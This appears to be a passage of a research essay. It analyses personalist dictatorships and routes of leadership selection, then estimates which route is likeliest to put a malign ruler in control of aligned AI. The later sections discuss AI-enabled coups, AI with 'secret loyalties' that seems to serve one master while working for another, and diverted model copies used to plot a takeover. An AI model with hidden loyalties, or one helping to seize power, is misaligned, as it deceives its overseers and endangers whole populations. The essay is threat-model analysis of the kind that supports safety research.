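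The cross-country studies barely capture these events. The Geddes data begin in 1946, so they exclude Hitler and cover only Stalin's last seven years. The killings Alemán studied are murders of political opponents without due process, which excludes famine deaths. The scale also has a minimum score, so a regime that kills millions can score only a little worse than one that kills thousands.

Alemán describes the regimes of Stalin, Mao and the Khmer Rouge as highly personalistic, with complete control over party and society. If that is right, one man or a small circle captured the party in each case, and classifying these as party regimes obscures that. Giving a regime one label for its whole life can understate the difference between strongman rule and other rule. Suppose mass killing occurs in 10 percent of the years when a strongman rules and 1 percent of other years. A party regime that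 lasts 60 years, 20 of them under a strongman, would average 4 percent. A regime labeled personalist that lasts 20 years, with a fully dominant ruler for 15 of them, would average about 7.8 percent. The second regime's rate is only about twice the first's, even though mass killing is ten times as frequent in strongman years as in other years.

The reasoning becomes circular if we call any party leader who kills millions a personalist ruler, because then institutionalised parties can never be blamed for such killing. Blattman and colleagues note that the six measures code Mao's rule inconsistently, so the data do not settle the matter. The timing also complicates any simple claim that personalist rule caused these deaths. The Soviet famine came after Stalin had beaten his main rivals, but four or five years before he destroyed the Central Committee. During the Great Leap, China's leaders still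 met and argued. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in 1959, Mao dismissed him and the other leaders gave way. By 1962 some of them had helped to reverse the policy.

The party organisation probably made these disasters larger. A ruler needs officials in every village to take grain from every village, and in China those officials had careers to protect. Amin had no comparable organisation. A capable party can therefore do more harm than a lone dictator if nobody in it can stop the leader. After Stalin and Mao died, their parties continued to govern with much of the same organisation, and neither caused deaths on that scale again.

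That comparison is stronger evidence against personalism than the labels are, though the survivors had also learned from what happened. A party with a collective leadership can still be brutal. Vietnam never scored above the world average for personalism, yet its 1950s land reform killed thousands.

### When a ruler dies by chance

If personalist rulers do more harm because of who they are, replacing them should change what the government does. But rulers usually lose office when something else, such as the economy, is also changing. Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken avoided this problem in *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) by studying 57 leaders who died in office from illness or accident between 1945 and 2000. Because the timing of these deaths doesn't depend on the economy, any unusual change in growth afterwards should come from the change of leader.

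They could not simply ask whether growth went up, because some leaders were better than their successors and some were worse. Instead they tested whether growth changed by more than usual, in either direction. Suppose growth each year is the country's normal rate plus the leader's contribution plus luck. The expected squared change in average growth, from the *T* years before a death to the *T* years after, is

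$$\frac{2\sigma^2}{T} + 2\lambda^2(1-\rho)$$

where σ is the typical size of a year's luck, λ is the typical difference that a leader makes, and ρ is the correlation between one leader's contribution and the next one's. If leaders don't matter, λ is zero and only the luck remains.

Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leaders changed growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. Suppose luck typically moves a single year's growth by 5 points, and we compare average growth in the five years before and after a leader's death. Luck alone then produces a typical change of 3.2 points. If leaders' effects typically vary by 1.5 points, and each leader's effect is unrelated to the last one's, the typical change rises only to 3.8. The rise in China's growth after Mao therefore proves little by itself, and the method needs dozens of deaths.

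The effect was strongest in autocracies, particularly where the ruler faced few constraints, and there was no clear effect in democracies. So autocracies seem to give more scope to whoever is in charge. This doesn't show that they choose worse people, because the test would detect differences between leaders even if a fair lottery filled the top post. The test would also miss a system that reliably replaced one bad ruler with another, because ρ in the formula would be close to 1.

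A ruler's death also usually replaces someone who has had years to accumulate power with someone who has not. If power makes people govern badly, growth might recover after a death even if the successor is no better a person. But this effect should raise growth after most deaths, whereas differences between people should raise it after some and lower it after others.

Researchers can test selection more directly by combining leaders' chance deaths with a trait the leaders had before taking office. Besley, Montalvo and Reynal-Querol did this in *Do Educated Leaders Matter?* (2011), using more than 1,000 leaders since 1875, and found higher growth under more educated ones. The same design could work for ruthlessness, if someone could code it from leaders' earlier careers and measure killings or prisoners instead of growth. Average growth under a leader is also a poor guide to what that leader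 contributed, as Easterly and Pennings found in *Leader Value Added* (2020).

### The same ruler with more power

Following one ruler over time holds the person constant. If his conduct gets worse as his power grows, differences between him and other people can't explain the change. A yearly score helps most here because a lifelong regime label can't change while he is in office.

Niyazov ran Turkmenistan before the Soviet Union collapsed and stayed on as president. At independence in 1991 he had little personal control over the security forces. Chin and colleagues describe how he then purged officials, gave key posts to members of his clan and promoted loyalists in the former KGB, which crushed the opposition and drove many dissidents abroad. He became president for life in 1999. When he died in 2006, his successor, Gurbanguly Berdymukhammedov, built a personality cult of his own and kept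 favouring the same clan.

Little in Niyazov's record under Soviet supervision predicted how he would later rule, so power might have changed him. But his successor behaved similarly, which suggests that the system shaped both men, unless Niyazov had surrounded himself with people like himself.

A ruler who gets worse in office may always have wanted to jail his critics and only now be able to. We can't tell from an average whether power changed rulers or let them do what they already wanted. Suppose repression rises by an average of 15 points on a 100-point scale when rulers escape their colleagues' control. That would happen if power corrupted nearly everyone and made each ruler about 15 points worse, but also if 30 percent of rulers were malign from the start and got 50 points worse while the rest stayed the same.

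If power corrupts all rulers equally, the differences between them should stay about the same as constraints weaken, but if it brings out traits they already had, those differences should grow. Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter most where constraints are weakest fits the second explanation, as does the wider spread of growth rates that Blattman and colleagues found in autocracies. But both results are about economic growth, and they could also reflect differences in competence.

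It would help to find rulers who became more powerful for reasons unrelated to their own choices. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite research in which rising oil revenue led to more personalist rule, since a ruler with his own income needs fewer allies. The world oil price is unrelated to how kind a ruler is. But oil also pays for prisons and police, so this would not be a clean test either.

### Four explanations

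At least four explanations could account for the link between personalist rule and harm, and more than one may be true:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What could separate it from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Bad people win | Signs of cruelty before the ruler takes office, and a change in conduct when someone else takes over | Records of earlier careers, combined with rulers' natural deaths |
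| Power changes people | Most rulers get worse as their power grows, even those with mild records | The same ruler before and after an outside boost to his power |
| Insecurity forces cruelty | Repression rises after threats and falls when the ruler is safe | Plots that failed by luck, compared with similar periods without a plot |
| Troubled countries produce both | Successive rulers behave alike, whoever they are | Rulers who arrived by different routes in the same country |

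Insecurity matters too. Alemán found that riots, guerrilla war and movements to overthrow the regime were associated with more killing in at least some of his models. After losing the 1991 Gulf War and facing Shia and Kurdish uprisings, Saddam Hussein created a new internal security force under his younger son and filled it with kinsmen and loyal tribesmen. A study that compared his power with his repression in those years might attribute the repression to his power when fear had caused it.

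But fear does not explain everything. If new regimes killed mainly because they were insecure, they should have killed less as they aged, but Alemán found no significant decline. Sudduth showed that dictators also tend to purge when coups are unlikely, and Stalin's old rivals were no longer a threat when he had them shot. In theories of degenerate autocracy, a ruler with such a record has good reason to fear losing office, but the reason is what he has already done.

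Argentina offers unusually direct evidence of intentions that came before power. The armed forces planned their "dirty war", which killed 20,000 to 30,000 people, before the coup of March 1976. Alemán also cites research showing that officers who didn't share the leadership's ideology carried out the dirty war with less zeal. This is evidence that selection matters in autocracies generally, but not that personalist regimes select worse people, because the junta was not personalist.

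The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that trouble in a country both brings personalist rulers to power and causes the harm attributed to them. Blattman and colleagues control for fixed differences between countries and for recent income, but a civil war can bring a strongman to power and wreck the economy at the same time. Their estimates are causal only if controlling for recent income accounts for all such shocks.

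Suppose that personalist rulers score 10 points worse than others on some measure of repression, and that studies of the same ruler over time attribute 6 of those points to the growth of his power. Differences in character could directly explain at most the other 4 points, and some of those could be due to personalist rulers governing more troubled countries. But part of the 6 could also come from malign rulers doing what they had always wanted to do. Such studies therefore settle little about selection, which might explain almost none of the gap or most of it.

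The evidence that concentrated power leads to more harm is stronger than the evidence that personalist rulers were worse people to begin with. The end of the Soviet Union suggests how much constraints can matter. Niyazov and Leonid Kravchuk both rose through the Soviet Communist Party and became presidents of independent states in 1991. Niyazov became president for life in Turkmenistan. Kravchuk had been the party's ideology chief in Ukraine, a job that involved policing what people could say. But as president he faced a quarrelsome parliament and strong regional politicians, and he left office when he lost the 1994 election. The comparison can't show that the two men were alike, because the party may have promoted a different sort of person in Ukraine than in Turkmenistan.

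## Which route is likelier to put a malign ruler in control of aligned AI?

Kravchuk could hardly have stayed president of Ukraine after losing the 1994 election without help from soldiers and officials. A ruler with aligned AI might not need their help. Most people who write about AI and concentrated power worry about someone seizing control of a democracy, above all the United States, but much of their reasoning also applies to countries where one person or party already rules.

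### Ruling without people

Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled seizures of power at the research group Forethought, argues in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that AI could end rulers' dependence on soldiers and officials. He told Selcuk Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that officials can, for example, deliberately slow a surveillance programme they think unlawful, whereas developers could program AI to obey completely.

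Soldiers and politicians with power of their own have sometimes decided who ruled. Khrushchev stayed in power in 1957 partly because of a defence minister who commanded aircraft, and President Alemán of Mexico gave up a second term because Cárdenas, a former president, could resist him. If machines fly the aircraft and run the party offices, a defence minister or former president has much less to bargain with. Meng found that succession rules work when they give someone other than the ruler real power, so AI could make such a rule useless by removing that power, even if nobody repeals the rule.

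Institutionalised autocracies have more checks on the ruler left to lose, since a personalist ruler has already subdued most of the people who could refuse him. But a party could keep its AI under joint control, for instance by requiring several leaders to approve important orders. *China won't win the AI race, but would it be much worse* (2026) argues that the Chinese Communist Party is so intent on keeping power that it would treat any AI outside its control as a threat and might step in early. The same fear should make members of the Politburo wary of an AI that obeys only the general secretary. A commenter on the essay suggested that the party might use AI to enforce loyalty better than human officials can. That would mostly help whoever decides what counts as loyalty.

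Aligned AI also weakens the loyalty-competence trade-off. In the earlier example of the ruler and his vizier, when half of all threats were strong, the dull vizier was worth 7.1 to the ruler and the able one was worth 5.4. An AI adviser that recognised every threat and never took a bribe would be worth 9.5. When only one threat in ten was strong, the able vizier was worth 9.7, and the AI would be worth 9.9. The most insecure rulers therefore gain the most from an AI adviser.

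Bad advice has also made some malign plans fail. With a competent and obedient staff, a mediocre ruler could carry out whatever he wanted, good or bad.

An autocrat would still have to trust the people who build the AI. Davidson warns of "secret loyalties", in which an AI appears to serve one master while working for another. Hundreds of people help to develop a leading model today, and some of them would probably notice tampering. But once AI does the research, one person at the top of the project could order the tampering. In an autocracy, the chief engineer would then be in the vizier's position, and an able engineer would be more dangerous to the ruler than a dull one. If the engineer succeeded, the AI would still be aligned in the narrow sense, but he would control it, and he would have taken power in a kind of coup.

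*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes the idea that AI helps autocrats in particular. It predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they can't threaten a machine into compliance and automation will leave them with many redundant and disaffected citizens. The first reason applies only to AI that escapes its controller, which aligned AI by definition does not do. The second could hold, though disaffected citizens are less dangerous to a ruler whose security forces never refuse an order.

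*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared existing AI systems across political regimes and found that the features that enable authoritarian control don't match regime type neatly. These features also don't require very advanced or accurate AI. A constitution or a strong party therefore doesn't guarantee that a government will keep such systems out.

### A choice that nobody can correct

Until now, every ruler has eventually died, and successors have sometimes undone part of the damage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how AI could prevent this. A regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so the workforce's loyalty would never drift. The ruler would need fewer human supporters, and might also be able to make commitments that bind indefinitely.

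If that is right, the ruler in power when the AI arrives matters far more than any earlier one. A dynasty's drift back towards average character is reassuring only if the founder has successors. If he gets the AI and makes his rule permanent, the 30 percent chance of a malign ruler in the earlier example never falls. Term limits also lose their main benefit of removing a bad president after six years.

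It is uncertain whether anyone could rule forever. When Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* appeared on the forum LessWrong, a commenter argued that human rulers have some reassuring weaknesses. They sleep, they want affection, other people can harm them, and their children may turn out kinder. Another commenter replied that a ruler with strong AI might find ways around most such weaknesses, including death. Even a ruler who died could leave behind AI that kept following his instructions.

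Two estimates of the danger differ widely, but they cover different events and so don't directly conflict. The discussion under David Althaus's essay *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* mentions Stephen Clare's estimate that a totalitarian regime has about a 1 in 30,000 chance of controlling the world indefinitely. A commenter there thought the chance might be above 1 percent that a totalitarian or fanatical regime will control a sizeable part of humanity's future and cause vast suffering. If permanent rule turns out to be impossible, later successions and the routes that lead to them will still matter.

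### Who is in office when AI arrives?

The first ruler to get the AI is whoever holds office at the time, and rulers who stay longer are more likely to be that person. If malign rulers stay for *T*<sub>m</sub> years on average and benign ones for *T*<sub>b</sub>, then at a random date

$$\text{odds that the ruler in office is malign} = \text{odds among new rulers} \times \frac{T_m}{T_b}$$

Suppose half of new rulers are malign, and that malign rulers stay in office for 20 years and benign ones for 10. A malign ruler is then in office two-thirds of the time, so the difference in length of stay raises the odds of malign rule as another selection filter would.

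This effect can be large even when many rulers don't last long. If half of a country's rulers last two years and the other half eighteen, the ruler in office on a random day has a 90 percent chance of being one who lasts eighteen.

How long rulers stay varies a lot between regimes:

| Rulers | Period | Number | Average stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexican presidents under a six-year limit | 1934–2000 | 11 | 6 years |
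| Soviet party leaders after Stalin | 1953–1991 | 5 | 8 years |
| Vietnamese party leaders | 1986–2024 | 5 | 8 years |
| Chinese party leaders Jiang and Hu | 1989–2012 | 2 | 12 years |
| Trujillo, Mobutu and Amin | 1930–1997 | 3 | 24 years |
| Kim Il-sung and Kim Jong Il | 1948–2011 | 2 | 32 years |

Trujillo, Mobutu and Amin are a biased sample of coup leaders, since few people remember those who fell within months. In Besley and Reynal-Querol's data, which include democracies, hereditary leaders stayed in power more than twice as long as others.

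None of this shows whether malign rulers stay longer than benign ones under the same system. They seem likely to where a ruler can extend his own time in office, because malign rulers should be readier to jail or kill the people who might remove them. But cruelty also makes enemies. Macías Nguema lasted eleven years in Equatorial Guinea before his nephew overthrew him and had him shot.

Fixed terms remove the bias if everyone obeys them, because a malign president then leaves on the same day as a benign one. Rule for life can do much the same in a secure monarchy, where both good and bad kings stay until they die. The bias is greatest where how long a ruler stays depends on what they are willing to do to keep power.

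However, powerful AI will not arrive at a random date. Davidson told Gultasli there is perhaps a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, within five years. Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*. If he wins the fourth term that observers expect, he will be in office until about 2032. On Davidson's timeline, China, the autocracy with the strongest AI industry, has probably already chosen the ruler who will get powerful AI.

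### Are people who seize power unusually bad?

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson argues that people vary hugely in how kind they are, and that those willing to use AI to take over the world are more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism). They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which he thinks an AI is less likely to be. He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

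Davidson describes the people who seize power as those whose values fall below some threshold, but says this isn't quite right because the decision to seize power depends more on respect for law, property and other people's freedom than on long-term goals. That makes his argument a weaker guide to malice, because a person might break every rule to take power and still want others to live well.

William MacAskill, also of Forethought, makes a similar claim. A comment on *How to make the future better* quotes him as saying that becoming a global dictator selects for Machiavellianism and sadism. The commenter agrees that this was true in the past but thinks an AI-enabled takeover might depend less on political manoeuvring and more on technical understanding and foresight. This is plausible for someone inside an AI company but less so in an autocracy, where an engineer can get near the most powerful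 systems only if the ruler or the party trusts him, and where generals and security chiefs would compete to control those systems.

In a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out how such a takeover might happen. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson says someone could subvert the existing army, build a new force of his own, or win office legally and then remove the checks on his power. More than 200 military coups succeeded in the second half of the twentieth century. AI would also help plan the takeover. A developer's computers might run hundreds of millions of copies of a system as good as top human experts, so someone who secretly diverted 1 percent of them would have the equivalent of at least a million people plotting for him.

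These arguments apply most strongly to leaders who win power in a struggle. A king's eldest son or a party secretary whose turn has come may never have decided to seize power. But AI coups could also happen in monarchies and party regimes, so any route could turn into a struggle at the last moment. They could happen in democracies too. Davidson thinks the United States may become almost the only country that controls the most powerful AI. If so, the first autocrat to control it might be an American who had just overthrown the country's democracy.

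### Comparing the routes

The odds formula lets us compare the routes, though nobody has measured its inputs. The table starts from a pool in which 5 percent of people are malign. The selection factor is how many times more likely a malign person is than a benign one to pass all the filters on a route. The staying factor is how many times more likely a malign ruler is than a benign one to still be in office when AI arrives. The ranges for both factors are judgements based on the evidence about each route.

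| Route | Selection factor | Staying factor | Chance that the ruler is malign: middle (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule that everyone obeys | 1–4 | 1 | 10% (5–17%) |
| Inheritance by birth order | 1–4 | 1 | 10% (5–17%) |
| Party promotion, collective leadership | 1–4 | 1–1.5 | 11% (5–24%) |
| Inheritance, ruler picks the heir | 1–9 | 1 | 14% (5–32%) |
| Party promotion, then one-man rule | 1–4 | 1–4 | 17% (5–46%) |
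| Victory in a struggle | 2–12 | 1–2.5 | 29% (10–61%) |

A party regime's ladder gets a low selection factor because most of what helps officials climb it, such as patronage ties, youth and a tolerable reputation among colleagues, has no clear connection with malice. The factor is probably above 1, because officials who refuse to take part in repression tend to drop out. The written-rule row assumes that leaders climb the same ladder but leave office on time.

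The range for inheritance by birth order covers a founder's son and grandson under different assumptions about how much of his character passes on. A ruler who picks his heir can raise or lower the chance that the heir is malign. If the founder in the earlier example has three sons and chooses one like himself whenever he can, the heir has a 19 percent chance of being malign, compared with 11 percent if the eldest inherits.

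A single contest that favours the ruthless might multiply the odds of a malign ruler by only about 1.6, as in the earlier example. The range goes up to 12 because someone who wins power in a struggle has usually been through several such contests, chose to enter them, and may have purged his allies afterwards.

The ranges overlap so much that the order of the top three rows is not meaningful, but victory in a struggle does stand out. Suppose each range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true factor, and the factors vary independently, each following a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. Struggle is then worse than birth order or an obeyed rule about 97 percent of the time, worse than collective party promotion about 94 percent, worse than a ruler's chosen heir 85 percent, and worse than one-man rule within a party 78 percent.

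Changing the share of malign people in the starting pool changes the percentages but not the ranking of the routes. If 1 percent of people are malign, the middle estimate of the chance of a malign ruler is 7 percent for struggle and 2 percent for collective party promotion. If 15 percent are, the estimates are 58 and 30 percent. But the ranking could change if the routes draw on different pools. People who go into politics may be worse on average than the general population, which would make birth order look better than every route that starts with ambition.

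The ranking could also fail because a party career has so many steps. Suppose an official passes six filters on the way to the top, and each lets malign people through 1.4 times as often as benign ones. Hardly anyone would notice such a small bias at a single promotion, but over six steps it multiplies the odds by about 7.5, roughly as much as the two factors for struggle do at their middle values. The promotion data don't rule this out, because researchers have measured growth and connections but haven't measured cruelty.

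### When one man takes over the party

A party regime that has become personalist combines features of several routes. Its ruler rose through the ranks, spent decades under superiors who could dismiss him, and then removed the limits on his own power. A malign leader may be likelier to do that, but so may a benign one who fears prison or thinks nobody else can do the job. With the ranges in the table, and assuming both leaders rose through the same ranks, about 87 percent of the time he is likelier to be malign than a leader who accepted the limits.

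The difference is larger for control of AI, because a leader can hold the top office without controlling the AI. Under a collective leadership, a ruler who wants sole control has to take it from his colleagues. Suppose 11 percent of such leaders are malign and half of those succeed. A malign leader then ends up in sole control in about 6 percent of cases. A personalist ruler has sole control from the start, so the figure for personalist rulers is the full 17 percent who are malign.

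However, in the same calculation, 38 percent of the leaders who do take the AI from a collective leadership would be malign, compared with 11 percent before. The share rises because seizing control at that moment is itself evidence that a leader is malign.

Otherwise the colleagues keep joint control, and the outcome depends on all of them. If each of the seven members of a Standing Committee had an 11 percent chance of being malign, and their characters were independent, the chance of a malign majority would be only about 0.4 percent. In practice their characters would not be independent, because the same patrons promoted them. A committee of mostly benign people can also go along with something terrible, as China's leaders did during the Great Leap Forward. Joint control is still a real protection, and a party loses it when one man takes over.

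China is now close to this case. The 17 percent is a rough figure for a type of ruler and is weak evidence about Xi himself. His decisions are better evidence. If he left office before powerful AI arrived, the risk would probably be higher. He has no declared heir, and many of the people around him owe their posts to him, so a power struggle might well decide who succeeds him. The years just after a personalist ruler's death may be an especially dangerous time for such a country to get aligned AI.

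### Would a secure ruler be kinder?

Davidson raises an objection to his own argument. Many people with dark traits do harm because they gain from it, and a world leader with very advanced technology would have less to gain. Seth Herd takes this much further in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), arguing that secure power "probably purifies".

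Herd reasons that most people have more empathy than sadism, and that rulers have done most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. He thinks famines caused by poor management have killed far more people than malice has killed directly. One of his examples is a Soviet regional boss who promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, would get honest advice and could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing himself. Herd expects most people in that position to become better over decades of safety and reflection. He puts the chance of a good or very good outcome at 90 to 99 percent, and the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 percent.

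A critic of the essay replied that ordinary wickedness means hurting other people for even a small gain, so the absence of large gains is little comfort. In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's article, one commenter doubted that human wants are ever satisfied, since people in rich countries keep seeking more and share little with strangers. The commenter also argued that Hitler was considerate to his inner circle partly because he needed them, and that otherwise he might have killed nearly everyone. Herd also relies on the ruler asking his AI for help becoming wiser, but according to a reply in *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one*, most people would never think to ask.

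Herd's range for horrible rulers includes the 5 percent used in the table, so the main dispute is about everyone else. If Herd is right, few people are malign in the sense used here, and many who look malign are frightened or greedy. The gap between the routes would also be narrower. If 60 percent of benign candidates turn ruthless under pressure, instead of the 30 percent assumed earlier, one power struggle multiplies the odds of a malign ruler by only 1.2, and how a ruler reached the top is much weaker evidence of whether he is malign.

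*How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be* applies the idea to China. If everyone knew that overthrowing the party was impossible, its leaders might tolerate protest and free speech, and small drones could stop the few people who turned to violence. But the essay also notes that authoritarian regimes have rarely relaxed control even when firmly entrenched. This is moderately strong evidence against Herd's view, though he would answer that no past regime was truly safe.

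A ruler would not be secure while he was still acquiring the AI, and he would know that his rivals at home and abroad had their last chance to stop him. Herd accepts that this period could be bad. If AI lets rulers make lasting commitments, a frightened ruler might also make some that he can't take back once he is safe.

### Could a party choose something worse than selfishness?

A selfish ruler may lose interest in hurting people once he has everything he wants, but a fanatic might still want to hurt them. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) defines fanaticism by absolute certainty, a division of humanity into good and evil, and willingness to use any means. It judges that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that fanatical actors caused 69 percent of deaths from mass violence in that time. It also points out that an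 AI that faithfully served Stalin would probably not bring about utopia.

Herd's cure is also least likely to work on fanatics, because they regard doubt as betrayal and would not want an adviser to change their minds. Althaus adds that others could bargain with a selfish ruler. Someone who cares only about his own comfort might accept a payment to run his economy in a way that causes less suffering. A ruler who thinks his enemies deserve to suffer would want much more to spare them.

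If parties promote believers, party promotion could be more dangerous than it appears in the table. The Chinese party tests for political steadfastness, and Iran's supreme leader has to satisfy an assembly of clerics. But history gives at least as much reason to worry about leaders who gain power through struggle. Hitler and Mao led movements that were fighting for power, and Stalin rose in a party that had won it only a few years earlier. None of them climbed the ranks of an established ruling party. Leaders who did, such as Brezhnev, Jiang and Hu, look more like careful administrators than fanatics. A party that has ruled for decades attracts people who want a career, and it can test their statements more easily than their beliefs.

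The death tolls also depend on how fanaticism is defined. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a sociologist from Indonesia pointed to that country's massacres of 1965–66, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with American encouragement. One co-author replied that fanatical anti-communism largely drove them. That may be right, but if an ideology can count as fanatical because its followers killed enough people, the link between fanaticism and mass killing is partly true by definition. The co-authors say that they are not historians and are unsure of many of their classifications.

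Their survey raises a separate worry about the pool of people from which leaders are drawn. They asked 1,084 people in several countries about endless punishment. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan agreed that if hell did not exist, we should create it, and also said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves unbearable pain forever. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19 to 25 percent did. Online surveys on abstract questions are unreliable, and a commenter on the essay about China suspected that Chinese respondents had answered less carefully. People can also easily agree with a statement they don't mean. Still, if even half of these respondents meant what they said, malign people could well make up more than 5 percent of the pool in every country surveyed.

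### Mild heirs and strong generals

Inheritance by birth order does well in the table because it selects for almost no traits, but that means it doesn't select for ability either. An heir who has never had to outwit anyone may be a poor judge of who should build his AI and whose orders it should follow. A working AI that obeyed him could make up for most of his weaknesses, but until he had one he would depend on engineers and security chiefs, any of whom might arrange for the AI to obey them instead.

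Inheritance compares less well with the other routes if the heir might lose control of the AI. Suppose an heir has a 10 percent chance of being malign, and anyone who takes the AI from him has a 29 percent chance, the same as the winner of a power struggle. If the heir has even a one in ten chance of losing control, the overall risk of a malign ruler is about 12 percent, no better than the 11 to 12 percent for party promotion. If he has a one in three chance, the risk rises to about 16 percent, close to that for a party under one-man rule.

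Iran may already have a ruler in this position. If Revolutionary Guard commanders make the key decisions there, as some former intelligence officials think, any AI that the Iranian state acquires will probably obey them, whatever Mojtaba Khamenei is like. In Saudi Arabia, Mohammed bin Salman controls the security forces himself, but he was not next in line by birth, so he counts as an heir picked by a ruler.
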